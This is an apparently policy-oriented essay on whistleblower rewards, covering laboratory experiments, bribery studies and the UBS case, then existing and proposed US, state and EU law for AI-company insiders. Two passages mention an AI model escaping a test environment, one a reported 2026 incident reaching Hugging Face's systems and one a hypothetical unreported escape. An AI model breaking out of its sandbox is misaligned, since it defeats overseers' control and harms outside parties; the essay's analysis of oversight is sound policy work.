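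In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran a game with 505 participants in groups of five. Everyone started with 100 points, worth five euro cents each. Player A could change the division, raising A and B to 120 points, cutting C to 60 and leaving D and E at 100. B, C and D saw A's choice, and each could pay 6 points to report it to E, who could then take points away from A. The computer picked one of the three at random and carried out that person's decision, so none of them could leave the reporting to someone else.

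The instructions avoided words like "misconduct". Different groups then faced different incentives, and the share willing to report was:

| | Player who gained (B) | Player who lost (C) | Unaffected player (D) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 71% | 18% | 33% |
| Told to report, no money | 47% | 76% | 41% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 100% | 88% | 77% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
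| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 100% | 89% | 94% |

The smaller reward left a reporter 20 cents better off after the cost of reporting, and it more than doubled the reporting rate. The larger reward was worth eleven times as much after costs but added only 12 percentage points to the rate, an increase that could be due to chance. It mainly affected the players who had gained from the misconduct.

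Most victims would report without a reward, so a program gains little from paying them. Rewards matter more for people with a stake in keeping quiet. That fits the New York tax study, in which the whistleblower law had less effect at companies that gave employees more stock options.

In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, fines for silence worked slightly better than rewards. Outside the laboratory, though, an agency can fine a silent employee only if it finds out what the employee knew, and it needs whistleblowers because it lacks that kind of information. They therefore think rewards are the better tool in practice.

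A second experiment, with 364 participants, changed who received the report. When the person with the power to punish had also lost money, 76% of victims reported, compared with 44% when that person was unaffected and 41% when that person had profited. Victims seem to have guessed that someone who had profited would go easy on the offender, and the average punishment did fall from 73 points to 8. An employee whose company makes money from a fraud has the same reason to doubt its internal hotline.

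### Smiley faces and rewards

Reporting also affects how others see the whistleblower. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this in *Motivating Whistleblowers* with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six students played the public and others formed firms of a manager and two employees. To build some loyalty, the members of each firm first did small tasks for shared pay, such as guessing whether Klee or Kandinsky had painted a picture.

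The manager could then double the firm's bonus fund by solving hard multiplications, or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. The employees shared in the fund, so they gained from the crime. An employee who reported it lost $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In half the conditions the employee also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50.

Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew the crime was costing them money, and whether those members could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. Between 20 and 34 employees were assigned to each combination.

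| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and had no effect in the fourth. They also didn't damage whistleblowers' reputations. Across all conditions, 63% of the public sent whistleblowers a smile and 4% sent a frown, and nobody sent a frown to a whistleblower who had received a reward.

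The chance of being judged made employees less willing to report when the public didn't know it was losing money. When the public did know, the chance of being judged made employees more willing to report, but only if there was also a reward. Butler and colleagues suggest that the law should hide whistleblowers' identities in some kinds of fraud and reveal them in others, depending on how visible the harm is. US practice happens to roughly match this, since the SEC keeps its informants' identities secret while relators in health care cases are usually named eventually. However, a smile from a stranger is very different from a hostile newspaper story, and the students' co-workers couldn't send any messages.

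### Does pay drive out conscience?

The case where rewards had no effect is the best evidence of crowding out in these two experiments. Butler and colleagues offer two explanations. Employees may feel a stronger duty when the public can see the harm, and the reward may weaken that feeling. Alternatively, employees may turn down the money to prove to themselves that they are loyal to the firm.

If visible harm created a stronger sense of duty, as in the first explanation, more employees should have reported without pay when the public knew of its loss. But the rates were nearly the same, at 5 of 22 employees when the public knew and 5 of 26 when it didn't. With groups this small, chance may partly explain the lack of a difference.

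Other experiments mostly agree with the three comparisons in which rewards worked. According to Butler and colleagues, Breuer (2013) let participants report each other's tax evasion and found that larger rewards led to more reports, with little sign of crowding out. Stikeleather (2016) found that rewards increased reports of theft from a company. Better-paid employees were more willing to report even without a reward, so a reward adds less at an employer that pays well.

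Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked people what they would do if they discovered fraud at work. As Schmolke and Utikal describe the results, people with a strong inner motive to report gave much the same answer whatever the legal incentives. People with a weak inner motive were most willing to report when rewards or fines were high. This suggests that money mostly influences people who lack a strong inner motive. But people's stated intentions are only weakly related to their actions, so a survey is weaker evidence than a game with real payments, even small ones.

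A reward doesn't have to go to the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that "prosocial" rewards, which leave the whistleblower personally worse off than cash would, motivated people no less than cash did. They also found weak evidence that these rewards make reporting seem more moral, an effect they did not find for cash. A company worried that cash would taint its employees' motives could try prosocial rewards in its internal program, though they would do little for someone who expects to lose a career.

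In both experiments, the reward was larger than the cost of reporting, so someone who lost their moral motive still had a selfish reason to report. Schmolke and Utikal accept that a smaller reward might have reduced reporting. Real insiders often face that situation, since about three in four qui tam suits pay nothing and the lost income can last for years. Offering them money may lead them to weigh the odds, see that they are poor, and decide not to report, when an appeal to conscience might have worked. An experiment could easily test this by charging participants 6 points to report and offering them 3.

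### What a few cents can measure

The stakes in Butler and colleagues' game were even smaller than they look. The computer carried out the decision of only one of the two employees and paid for one stage in four, and about 8% of managers broke the law. A promise to report therefore cost an employee about 2.5 cents on average, and the reward turned that into a gain of 2.5 cents. Even if employees expected half the managers to cheat, either amount was only about 16 cents. An employee actually reported the manager in only three of the 103 firms.

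People don't work out averages like this, and many probably just reacted to the $5. Still, it's hard to believe that a few cents tripled the reporting rate by outweighing loyalty to the firm. The reward may have worked partly as a hint that reporting was the right thing to do, as Butler and colleagues suggest. Schmolke and Utikal's results support this, because telling participants to report raised the rate from 33% to 55% without any payment.

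If so, these experiments are good evidence that offering a reward encourages reports, but poor evidence about how large the reward should be. Congress couldn't use them to judge whether an award share of 30% would bring in more insiders than 20%. The Journal of Business Economics has published Schmolke and Utikal's study, according to the University of Mainz's *Whistleblowing* (2025).

The games also leave out most of what makes reporting hard. Participants knew for certain what the offender had done, paid a fixed fee to report it, and collected the reward within the hour. Nobody could be fired or had to wait four years to learn whether the case had succeeded. Students also tend to have no mortgage and no twenty-year career in the industry they would be reporting. People with more to lose would surely report less often for the same fee and reward, though the effect of a reward on them could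 be larger or smaller.

The experiments are even weaker as evidence about deterrence. Player A chose the unfair division more often with the large reward (six of 18 groups) than without rewards (one of 17), even though A could expect to lose more. Without a reward, 33% of players would report and the average punishment was 66 points, so A could expect to lose about 22 points for a gain of 20. With the large reward, the expected loss was about 38 points. Perhaps some players thought choosing the unfair division would do the group a favor, since a reporter would collect the reward. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, managers broke the law slightly less often when there were rewards, but only about eight managers broke it in the whole experiment.

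### When employees can lie

In both games, a report revealed what A or the manager had actually done, so no one could make a false accusation. Even with truthful information, E took an average of 6 to 15 points from players who had left the equal division alone.

Some participants do lie when an experiment allows it. In a laboratory test of legal protection for whistleblowers, employees could make fraudulent reports as well as truthful ones. Both kinds increased under a loose rule that protected employees as long as they believed something was wrong. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, so real wrongdoers had less to fear. A stricter rule, which tied protection to the facts, reduced these problems.

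This experiment tested protection, and cash might work differently. A reward that the government pays only out of money it has collected looks more like the strict rule, because a false report rarely leads to a collection. Protection from retaliation starts much earlier, when nobody yet knows whether the report is true. The risk of lies may therefore come more from generous protection than from generous rewards. This doesn't justify weak protection, because honest employees often can't prove what they suspect, and a strict rule would leave them exposed. In the models of false reports, the risk also depends on how accurate the courts are, and the experiment can't show that for a particular country.

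### What whistleblowers say about their motives

Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 relators in cases against drug companies. Beri and Baker report that the relators' top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and they find this striking because the relators stood to receive a share of the money. The finding is evidence against the view that relators are bounty hunters, but it is weaker evidence that the money made no difference.

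People who have sued an employer for fraud have reasons to describe the decision as a moral one. That account sounds better to friends, journalists and future employers, and after years of litigation they may sincerely remember it that way. Feldman and Lobel's participants predicted that they would be more likely to report than other people would, which can't be true of everyone. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, list four ways of studying whistleblowing: recollections like these, imagined scenarios, staged situations and economic games. Only the last two let researchers observe what people do.

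Beri and Baker tried to correct for self-flattering accounts by comparing each whistleblower's incentives with those of colleagues who kept quiet. But even accurate accounts of motive can mislead readers about the effect of a reward.

Suppose 100 employees report fraud under a reward program, and 80 of them would have done so without it. The reward raised the number of reports by a quarter, but an interviewer who got honest answers from all 100 would hear that 80% acted on conscience and might conclude that the reward was unimportant. The interviewer would also miss anyone who would have reported on principle but was put off by the reward. Interviews with relators whose cases succeeded leave out those whose cases failed, who may well remember their decision with less pride.

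Whistleblowers' motives can overlap. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, 71% of victims would report without a reward, and nearly all would report with one. The reward changed the decision for some of them, perhaps because it covered a cost they had been unwilling to bear, even though an interviewer could fairly describe the whole group as wanting justice.

### Paying people who took part

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. Complicit whistleblowers often know the most and have the most to lose by talking. Rewarding them seems unfair to many people, and it might also make joining a fraud more attractive.

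Bribery experiments give the cleanest test of whistleblower rewards, because both sides are guilty. Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, compared rules under which only one party could turn itself in for a reward with rules under which both could. Allowing both was highly effective at deterring bribes. Under that rule, a builder who bribes an official for a permit and the official who takes the bribe must each trust the other not to report it for the reward.

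That distrust is much weaker between people who expect to meet again. Wu and Abbink (2013), in *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption*, found that rewards deterred corruption strongly in one-off dealings but only weakly in continuing ones. Suppose reporting pays $12,000 and each bribe is worth $5,000 to the official. The official does better to report if there will be no more bribes, but staying silent is worth $25,000 if the builder needs a permit every year for the next five years. Most corporate frauds resemble the second case, since the people involved work together for years.

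Experiments on price-fixing give more reason for caution about rewards. In a one-off game by Apesteguia and colleagues (2007), leniency for companies that confessed led to fewer cartels and lower prices. When the researchers added a reward, paid out of the other members' fines, many cartels formed and prices stayed high, according to Schmolke and Utikal. People may be willing to join a scheme if they can then be paid for exposing it.

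The best-known real case is Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at the Swiss bank UBS who told US authorities how the bank had helped Americans evade taxes. He went to prison for his own part in the scheme, and the IRS later paid him $104 million. It could do so because tax law bars an award after a conviction only if the crime arose from having planned and initiated the scheme. The other two programs have broader bars.

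At an award share of 15–30%, Birkenfeld's $104 million implies that the government collected between $347 million and $693 million. Even at the lower figure, it kept $243 million after paying him. Bank secrecy was the point of the scheme, so it's doubtful that an outsider could have supplied the same information. Schmolke and Utikal's results suggest that someone in Birkenfeld's position needs a reward to report more than a victim does. Among players who had profited from the misconduct, 12% would report without a reward and 78% would report for the larger one. Those players had only benefited from someone else's choice, though, and had committed no offense themselves.

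The chance of such an award seems a poor reason for a banker, especially a well-paid one, to join a tax fraud. A banker who put the chance of a similar payout at one in 1,000 would value it at $104,000 on average, before accounting for the risk of prison. The danger of encouraging fraud is greater when a participant can plan the scheme and choose when to start and report it. The tax law sensibly addresses this with its rule against paying planners.

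The public doesn't seem to mind whistleblowers being paid as much as one might expect. Butler and colleagues asked their students to judge four real whistleblowers, including the one in the UBS case. Approval was highest for a case against the hospital company Tenet, where the whistleblower was also paid, and lowest for the Enron accounting case, where nobody was. The cases differed in many other ways, so the rewards may not explain the difference in approval.

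The size of the award is harder to defend than the decision to pay it, because $50 million would probably have persuaded Birkenfeld just as well. A banker at another firm who read about the case would see that he received a very large payment, but also that he went to prison first. A promise of leniency, which only prosecutors can make, would probably do more to bring that banker forward than a larger award.

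## Existing law and proposals for AI company insiders

Someone who works at an AI company can already earn a whistleblower reward, but only if the company has misled investors, cheated the federal government or underpaid its taxes. None of the three programs pays for a warning that an AI system is dangerous.

### What an AI insider could claim now

Securities law covers private companies that sell shares as well as companies on the stock market. For example, an AI company might falsely tell investors that outside experts have tested its new model for dangerous abilities. An employee who reported the lie could claim an SEC award if it mattered to investors and the sanctions came to more than $1 million.

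In March 2024, in two early cases about AI, the SEC penalized the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. They paid $400,000 between them. SEC whistleblower awards require sanctions of more than $1 million, so a tip about either firm would have earned nothing. The SEC generally keeps company names out of its award announcements, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever paid an insider at an AI developer.

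The False Claims Act applies if an AI company sells to a federal agency and lies about the product. In the closest well-known case, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies systems with software security weaknesses. The Justice Department argued that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. The relator, a former employee, received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement.

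An AI developer that gave an agency false assurances about its security would face much the same argument. A relator could sue before any disaster, because the fraud lies in the false assurance. But the company must have broken a promise to a federal customer, so a relator has no claim if the company made no promise about safety or sells only to the public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also weaken a reward program through its contracts with employees. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticize the company or lose their vested equity (the share of the company they had already earned). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologized and backed down. In June,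 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI.

Lawyers for some OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower award and get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. If so, an employee could still have reported a fraud but would have expected no award.

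SEC Rule 21F-17 bans agreements that impede people from reporting to the Commission. The SEC can punish a company for imposing such an agreement even if it never silences anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Commission brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. A whistleblower whose tip led to a penalty of that size could receive $1.8–5.4 million. An AI insider could therefore earn an award for reporting such an agreement, without proving fraud.

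The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it doesn't help an employee whose contract forbids telling other officials about a dangerous model. A court might refuse to enforce that contract, but the employee has to decide whether to speak before a court rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

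### Dangers that break no law

A more basic problem with most AI safety warnings is that the danger may be legal. Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers by industry or subject, with separate statutes for railroads and food companies, for example. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important protection for AI staff is a California law, because most leading AI developers have their headquarters there. It protects employees who tell the government or their company about a violation of any law, but not those who report a serious danger that violates no law.

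*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results. It is doubtful whether the company has committed a crime, and also whether it could lawfully fire an employee who told the government.

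In a similar case in 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the risk and warned a government body.

Trade secrets law adds to that employee's risk. Since 2016 a federal statute has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who shows an official the test results of a dangerous but legal model could be both fired and sued.

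### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792, with H.R.3460 in the House) would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a federal violation connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a company's model. The bill would protect reports to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with authority to act, but not to the press.

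Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court if the department didn't act. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights. The bill provides no reward for whistleblowers and no fine for companies that retaliate.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has gaps even as a protection bill, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends deleting the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately, which appears in no comparable federal law. Under that wording, an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, in its defense.

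Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out researchers at independent testing organizations, who don't work for the developer but may be the first to see that it has reported only its flattering results. Congress made a similar mistake after the Enron scandal, when it protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary, and Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

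Whether back pay includes equity could matter as much as coverage. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose a company fires one of these engineers, who wins the case two years later. Double back pay would come to about $2.2 million if the court counted equity, but only $960,000 to $1.25 million if it counted cash alone. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count equity, but the bill doesn't mention it, so the engineer would have to decide whether to report without knowing.

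### Where the federal bills stand

The bill has sponsors in both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. But as of June 2026, its latest recorded action was its referral to that committee in May 2025, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

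That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reports that the House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate's 50–46 vote was too narrow to open debate on its own version, so senators had no chance to add amendments on the floor. POGO expected that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the Senate committee's text.

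According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026), Congress was still working with the House-passed text and that committee text in mid-October. Grassley and Coons therefore probably need the negotiators to add their protections. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027.

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill as the strongest of the federal proposals. They think all the proposals have some good features, such as protecting anyone who reasonably believes a report is true, but cover only people the company pays. Unpaid academics and outside testers would not be protected, although the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. Sayidali and colleagues mention no award for informants in any of these proposals.

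### State and European law

Unlike Congress, California and New York directly regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The European Union does too, and has set up a channel for reports about them. The fines below are for breaking those rules, and they don't go to the informant.

| | Who may report with protection | What they may report | Maximum fine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and matching defense amendment (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Federal violations, serious dangers, security weaknesses | None | None |
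| California, SB 53 (in force) | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Employees, former employees and contractors, under an older state law | Violations of law, dangers to public health or safety | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
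| European Union, AI Act (reporting channel open) | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work link | Violations of the AI Act | For developers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a high bar for reports of danger. Ganz and Koch describe its threshold as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists. SB 53 doesn't cover engineers who work on something other than safety, though the older California law still protects them when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 does require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

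The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues therefore treat the state as an exception. An AI company employee in New York is protected when reporting a much smaller danger than SB 53 requires.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees the largest models, opened an online tool for confidential and anonymous reports. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, which is faster than anything the SEC or IRS offers its informants. Ganz and Koch argue that deadlines like these matter because people mostly keep quiet when they expect nothing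 to happen.

### Awards for tips about chip smuggling

The proposal closest to paying AI informants covers AI chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces those restrictions. Smugglers evade the restrictions by using front companies and intermediaries. According to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have reportedly each done deals worth more than $100 million.

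The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10–30% of the fines the government collects. The Senate passed it unanimously on May 20, 2026. The amended text in the Congressional Record (2026) copies much of the SEC program, including the definition of original information and the right to report anonymously. Despite its name, the bill covers every violation of the export rules. Foreigners can claim awards, which is important because the violations happen largely abroad. People on US sanctions lists are ineligible, as are federal employees who learn of a violation in the course of their duties.

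The bill also tries to fix some known weaknesses of the SEC program:

- Officials must decide within 60 days whether a report is credible, and open a formal investigation if it is. They must then update the informant at least every 90 days. (The sponsors' announcement promised updates every 30 days.)
- They may ban anyone who has sent several reports that weren't credible. The SEC's three-claim rule covers only award claims.
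- An informant must submit the information under penalty of perjury to receive an award, and anyone who knowingly reports something false loses protection against retaliation.
- Fines from whistleblower cases go into a fund that pays awards first but can also pay for reviewing and investigating tips, work for which the SEC has few staff.

Compliance staff, internal auditors and some accountants generally can't claim awards for what they learn through their work. They can if they reported the problem inside the company at least 120 days earlier, if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if the disclosure is necessary to prevent serious financial harm. The 120-day wait gives the company time to act on the internal report.

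Suppose an insider reported an illegal sale of $100 million. Export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the fine could reach $200 million and the award $20–60 million. But the bill bases awards only on fines that the government collects, not on the value of seized goods. If agents seized the chips and the front company had no money, the insider would get nothing. Tips about distributors or manufacturers that could pay large fines would earn the largest awards. Collecting from smaller operators may be no easier than it was from Philadelphia's ambulance companies.

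The Commerce Department would also have discretion over whether to pay, since under the text it "may" give an award. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version pays only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million. For a fine of $800,000, an informant could receive $80,000–240,000 under the Senate version and nothing under the House version.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill. Its *Issue Brief* argues that the Bureau is seriously short of enforcement capacity and that the program would probably pay for itself through new penalties. The shortage could keep the program from paying for itself, because a tip brings in money only if someone has time to investigate it. Until the first fines arrive, the fund will be empty and the Bureau will have to pay the program's costs from its existing budget.

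The House Foreign Affairs Committee had sent its own version to the full House in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and the Senate's bill then went to the House. In July lawmakers planned to attach three other chip bills, but not the whistleblower bill, to the Senate defense bill, according to Sen. Banks's office's *Tech* (2026). Like Grassley's bill, the whistleblower bill will lapse in January if the House doesn't pass it first.

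Few employees of AI developers would have much to report under this bill, since developers mostly buy or rent chips. It would mainly apply to people at chip suppliers, server makers, shipping companies and data centers. But it is the only one of these federal proposals that would pay for information about AI.

### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose a central office with a broader scope, which would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. The tips would concern export controls, domestic AI rules and any future international agreement, since countries that sign one would have reason to cheat. When they wrote, they knew of only one other paper on whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's more theoretical *AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Beri and Baker studied people who had reported wrongdoing in other fields.

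The researchers drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, filling in 58 facts from interviews, news stories and academic work. Where the sources were unclear, the researchers gave a range. For example, 17 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the rate is 57–67%.

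The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and successful inside a large organization. At least 90% were insiders, and roughly four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported inside the organization, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Retaliation included harassment in at least 27% of cases, dismissal in at least 20% and death threats in at least 13%. Reporting hurt the careers of 43–57% of whistleblowers and helped those of 17–30%.

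Many of these people spoke up despite their doubts. At least 43% feared retaliation, 47% feared losing friends or standing, and 40% doubted that anyone would act on the report. All three figures could be much higher, since the sources often didn't cover the question. Such doubts are presumably stronger among people who stayed silent.

The evidence on financial motives is weaker than the 27% figure suggests. That figure is eight of 30 people, some of whom expected to gain from their own organization, as an auditor paid to find problems might. Only five (17%) hoped for money from outside, such as a share of a False Claims Act recovery, and four used a legal process that could have paid them. Because so few people could win a reward, the sample can't show how many more would come forward if rewards were available.

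Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally look for it before anyone complains.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect informants' identities with strong cybersecurity.
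7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicize the program, including through mandatory training.
9. Build trust, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service for people who are unsure whether to report.

Their own cases support the recommendations on retaliation fairly well. The support for rewards comes mostly from Givati's models, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record. In Givati's model, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and the whistleblower's loss. In their view, both could be very large in AI, where a company might gain a lead over its rivals by breaking a rule and an employee might give up an exceptionally well-paid career in a small, close-knit field. They therefore suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30%, unless the sanctions are large enough for that range to suffice.

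Beri and Baker caution that auditors may not need a reward, since finding problems is already their job. They also warn that a very generous program introduced all at once could backfire, because companies might use it as an excuse to resist audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and adding others over time.

The advice service may be the most useful idea for AI. Before a model has been used, an employee often can't tell whether it counts as high-risk under a regulation. Distress also makes the decision harder, and half of the 26 drug-company relators whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed reported stress-related health problems. The service would help employees by telling them whether they had reasonable grounds for a report, and it might also reduce the number of unactionable tips the office receives.

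The sample is limited as a guide to AI companies because it consists of famous successes and because the organization at fault was part of a government in 43% of the cases. Intelligence was the most common field, and the whistleblowers include Chelsea Manning, who sent military documents to WikiLeaks. A share of a fine would have meant little in cases like hers, because there was no company to fine. Cases against private employers are more relevant to AI companies, but the sample has only 16.

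### Advocates who leave rewards out

Many people who campaign for AI whistleblowers don't ask for rewards. The guide by Ganz and Koch covers protection, reporting channels, fines and the duties of agencies, but not payment for useful tips. It proposes fining companies a share of their revenue for retaliation, with the money ideally paid to the employee they harmed. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

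If a law adopted both ideas, an employee could receive more than most SEC award winners do. The money would compensate for retaliation, however, regardless of how useful the report was. An employee whose tip stopped a dangerous release would get nothing if the employer didn't retaliate. That seems fair as compensation. Such a law would do less for someone who expects subtler harm, such as a reputation for disloyalty among the few companies that hire for the same work, because a court could not easily trace that harm to a report.

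## Whether a reward scheme for AI companies could copy these programs

Medicare fraud is unusually well suited to a reward program. A hospital that overbills has broken a specific rule, its own records help prove it, and a court can use the size of the bills to calculate what the hospital owes. Insiders at AI companies may know about things that matter far more than an inflated bill, but their information often lacks one or more of these features.

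### What the programs rely on

An agency can share a fine with a whistleblower only if a company has broken a rule. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a developer could release a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law. California's SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for not following it. But each company writes its own framework, so rewards for reporting breaches would give companies a reason to promise less.

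The fine also has to be large enough for a share of it to be a worthwhile reward. The highest fine under New York's RAISE Act, $3 million, is less than the SEC's average whistleblower award in fiscal 2024.

Evidence is less of a problem because AI companies keep test results, training logs and messages about release decisions. These records can show whether a company ran a test or knew about an incident, but they may not show whether a model is safe, because experts can disagree about the results.

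Government staff also have to understand the tips. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI tips to have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. Insiders would probably send few tips at first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports them, has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. But people alarmed by a conversation with a chatbot might also write in, and an office that had to answer every tip could develop a backlog like the IRS's.

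The existing programs mostly deal with harm that can be measured in dollars, but a near miss with a dangerous model has no dollar value. This is probably the easiest gap to fill, because legislators can set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does. However, dollar amounts also help agencies decide which tips to read first, and an AI office would need another way to do this.

### Three tips about one company

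Suppose three employees of the same AI developer write to the government. A sales engineer says the company falsely assured a federal agency that outside experts had tested its model's defenses against data theft. A security engineer says a model broke out of its test environment and entered another firm's systems, and that the company told no one. A researcher who has read the test results for the next model believes it could help someone build a biological weapon, but the managers have read the same results and disagree.

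| | False assurance to a federal customer | Unreported safety incident | Belief that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Clear | Clear for the worst incidents, doubtful for others | Usually none |
| Fine or damages | Up to three times the loss | Up to $1–3 million under state law | None |
| Documents | Contract and test records | System logs and the missing report | Results that experts interpret differently |
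| Who can check | Justice Department and the customer | State officials, probably with outside help | Nobody with clear authority |
| Price of the harm | Comes from the contract | None, but a set fine can replace it | None |

The sales engineer can already bring a qui tam suit. The relator in the Illumina case received $1.9 million for a similar allegation about security. The legal questions would be familiar, such as whether the company knew its assurance was false.

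The security engineer has good evidence but a weaker claim. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition may not cover an escape that hurt nobody. The system for car safety is clearer. AIWI describes an insider whose reports to US regulators contributed to a recall of two million vehicles, and those regulators had safety standards to apply and the power to act on a defect. A reward could also work for AI incidents if the law defined them clearly and there was enough money to pay for a good tip.

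A reward doesn't work for the researcher because the agency has no good time to pay it. If the agency pays when it agrees with the researcher, it is paying for a persuasive argument. If it waits for the harm to happen, it pays too late. If the company cancels the release, nobody finds out whether the researcher was right.

Legislators could let an agency check part of this tip by requiring companies to report any test result above a set level. The researcher could then tell the agency that the company hadn't reported a result. This would help only with dangers that someone has written a test for.

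### What a researcher could earn and lose

No current AI safety law pays informants a share of its fines, so the figures below assume that all of these laws adopt the SEC's 10–30% share. They also assume that one tip in four succeeds, which is roughly the success rate of qui tam suits. That rate is probably optimistic for a new agency, since the IRS pays on only about one claim in 20.

| Fine | Award at 10–30% | Average value at a one-in-four chance |
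|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000–300,000 | $25,000–75,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | $300,000–900,000 | $75,000–225,000 |
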